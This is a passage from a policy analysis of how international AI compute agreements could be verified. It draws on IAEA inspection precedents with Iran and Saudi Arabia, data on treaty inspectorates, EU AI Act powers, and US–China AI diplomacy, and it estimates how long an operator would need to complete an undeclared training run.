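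An earlier referral had more effect. After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then passed a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The procedure was the same both times, but in 2006 no permanent member used its veto.

Iran says the attacks caused the present deadlock, and its ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied in November that the agency saw no technical obstacle (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in mid-November that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the second war, which began on 28 February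 2026, had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. In the previous quarter the agency had inspected only Bushehr.

On 13 November the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency therefore cannot give even the narrow assurance it gives for states without a Protocol, though the report is not evidence of a diversion.

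If inspectors return to Iran, they can still look for the uranium and weigh it. After a similar gap at a data center, they could never learn what had run there unless protected logs had kept recording. In 18 months without access, the hypothetical site could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for nearly 24 threshold-size runs.

### Saudi Arabia's partial substitute

In July 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United States signed an agreement that would let the kingdom enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. The Arms Control Association has criticised the agreement for not requiring Saudi Arabia to sign an Additional Protocol. In September IAEA head Rafael Grossi promised powers "very, very similar" to the Protocol's for the most sensitive activities, according to *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026).

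The text that went to the IAEA's Board in November copies the Protocol's notice periods for visits to any place on a "covered site". Reuters' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections* reports that these visits are possible only at declared sites. Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory': IAEA* quotes Grossi saying the agency will have access to conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing sites. Diplomats said in Reuters' *UN nuclear watchdog chief* that the Board approved the text. The US Congress had yet to approve the wider agreement.

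Grossi called the outcome "very satisfactory". He is a candidate for UN secretary-general, and Reuters notes that he needs the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States, to support or at least accept his candidacy. His judgement may still be right, but an inspectorate's independence depends partly on who can advance or block its leader's career.

The Saudi text leaves out the right to visit undeclared locations, which the Protocol's drafters added because of Iraq. An AI agreement with the same terms would let inspectors open any hall on the imagined campus at short notice, including one the operator had listed as empty, but not a warehouse across town holding 8,000 chips. Governments might find such terms easier to accept. Saudi Arabia accepted its terms as part of a deal for American technology, and an exporter of AI chips could likewise make inspection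 terms a condition of sale.

### Who has done the inspecting

Most arms control agreements do not use an agency like the IAEA. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, in which the most common arrangement was for states to inspect each other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, for example, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Other treaties create their own inspectorate or use an existing one.

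In two-party treaties, the parties' own inspectors carried out the inspections 95% of the time. Inspectors from an institution appeared in 47.4% of the mechanisms in treaties with more members, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. These percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms and 3 of 61, so the tenfold difference depends on only three bilateral cases. A difference in this direction still makes sense, because dozens of governments cannot readily arrange to inspect one another.

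Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give as examples the IAEA's cameras and seals and the nuclear test ban treaty organisation's 337 monitoring facilities. Part of the difference may come from what the treaties cover, since detecting underground explosions requires seismographs whether an institution or a state does the monitoring.

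Bilateral treaties are more useful models for protecting satellite monitoring. They contain all ten clauses in the database that forbid interfering with the other side's surveillance and all seven that forbid hiding things from it. A similar clause in an AI agreement could forbid operators from concealing the cooling equipment that makes a data center visible from above.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation for a multilateral AI treaty and advise against giving the job to the IAEA. The new organisation would mainly monitor power-grid data, chip exports, cloud use and any readings operators volunteered, and would do so continuously. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or at a government's request, and would make routine visits to the largest facilities. An anomaly in the computing data could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government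 would have to make the accusation.

The database records what states agreed to, not whether it worked, and no treaty in the analysis tested automatic triggers on computing. The rule described earlier for flagged power records would keep unnecessary visits to a handful a year. But a trigger depends on metered power, so it would not help with undeclared sites. It also cannot force a government to admit inspectors, a problem the IAEA has faced in Iran.

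For an agreement between only the United States and China, the historical precedent is that each side sends its own inspectors. Daley's joint secretariat would be a compromise.

Either arrangement needs people who understand AI. According to the Uppsala analysis, IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior frontier AI engineer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons organisation also limits staff to seven years, which drives experienced people away.

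Paying inspectors well looks affordable. At $500,000 each, the 232 inspectors in Shavit's estimate would cost $116 million a year, about 4% of the price of the chips at the hypothetical site. Inspectors who count chips or check seals would not need to be AI engineers. The harder problem is that specialists may leave for a company they have inspected.

Because AI changes quickly, it would also be hard to rely on a rule like the Protocol's, under which the Board approves new techniques for declared places. If approval took a year, a technique could be out of date before anyone used it.

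### Access rights that exist for AI

No government can currently send inspectors into another country's data centers to check compliance with an AI rule. Existing inspection rights belong to regulators and auditors within one jurisdiction, and many rules depend on what companies report about themselves. The United Nations brief on verification warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

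The European Union has the strongest legal power to inspect. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the company's documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The request must give reasons and a deadline. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

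Article 92 covers models, so it would help the Commission test what a model can do but would not let it count chips or look for an undeclared training run. Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028, but those audits will operate under state law and give foreign governments no right of entry.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Officials met its signatories on 3 December and announced the following dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal team and hire their own external auditors to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

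In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Evaluators who work inside a company don't have to give notice and could see far more than visiting inspectors, but a company that invites them can also withdraw their access.

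The table compares these rights with complementary access.

| Right | Notice | Scope | Who checks | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary access | Usually 24 hours, or two when inspectors are already on a site | Any place on a nuclear site, and other places to settle a question | IAEA inspectors | Possible Board finding and report to the Security Council |
| EU evaluation | Deadline set in the request | A general-purpose model, including its source code | The Commission or experts it appoints | A fine |
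| White House accord | None specified; dates for setting up controls | Model safety and internal controls | Company teams and auditors the companies hire | No legal penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | None needed | What the company lets them see | Outside evaluators | Loss of reputation |
| US–China dialogue | No visits | Exchange of views; reports of incidents | Neither side inspects the other | Nothing agreed |

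The European fine is a more certain penalty than a report to the Security Council, because the Commission can impose it without a vote by other governments. The Commission has this power only because the companies do business under European law. Neither the United States nor China has such authority over the other's government.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The dialogue between the two governments began with a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced it as a formal result, while Washington at first issued no similar statement. In September both governments confirmed the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in official texts quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

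Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims of the talks included avoiding misunderstandings and sharing good practice in testing advanced models. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of them.

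Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Such an agreement would be unusually difficult to monitor. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in weapons to face severe political obstacles.

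*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) examines how to turn a shared goal, such as "Humans will stay in control," into a concrete claim that the other side can check, such as "This site carried out no undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP last year." The Chinese scholar Wang Dong and the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding both worked on the paper.

Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Going by the names, audits and escorted visits would count as oversight, re-running a declared job from its records as proof, and chip logs, power meters and traffic recorders as infrastructure. All the existing rights in the table are forms of oversight. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research and testing.

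Cryptographic proofs would let the two governments exchange less information, because one side can verify a result without seeing the other's data, as Lawfare notes. Monitoring equipment would make a refusal easier to recognise, because there is a record of when a meter stops sending data, whereas a government can spend months arguing about whether a visit is safe, as Iran has.

### A refusal by a country with a veto

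The United States and China can each veto Security Council resolutions, so neither could expect the Council to punish the other for refusing an inspection. Their agreement would have to state the consequence of a refusal. The simplest would be to let one side stop declaring its own runs if the other stops admitting inspectors. Both would then lose the early warning that made Daley's bargain worth having, so each would have a reason to settle the dispute quickly.

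The agreement could also set the deadline according to how much computing the refusal might hide. Running at full speed, all 100,000 chips at the imagined site would reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in just under 12 days, while a single hall with 8,000 chips would need about 145 days. Negotiators could therefore take four months to settle a dispute over that hall without giving the operator enough time to hide a run of that size, but they would have less than two weeks to settle one over the whole site.
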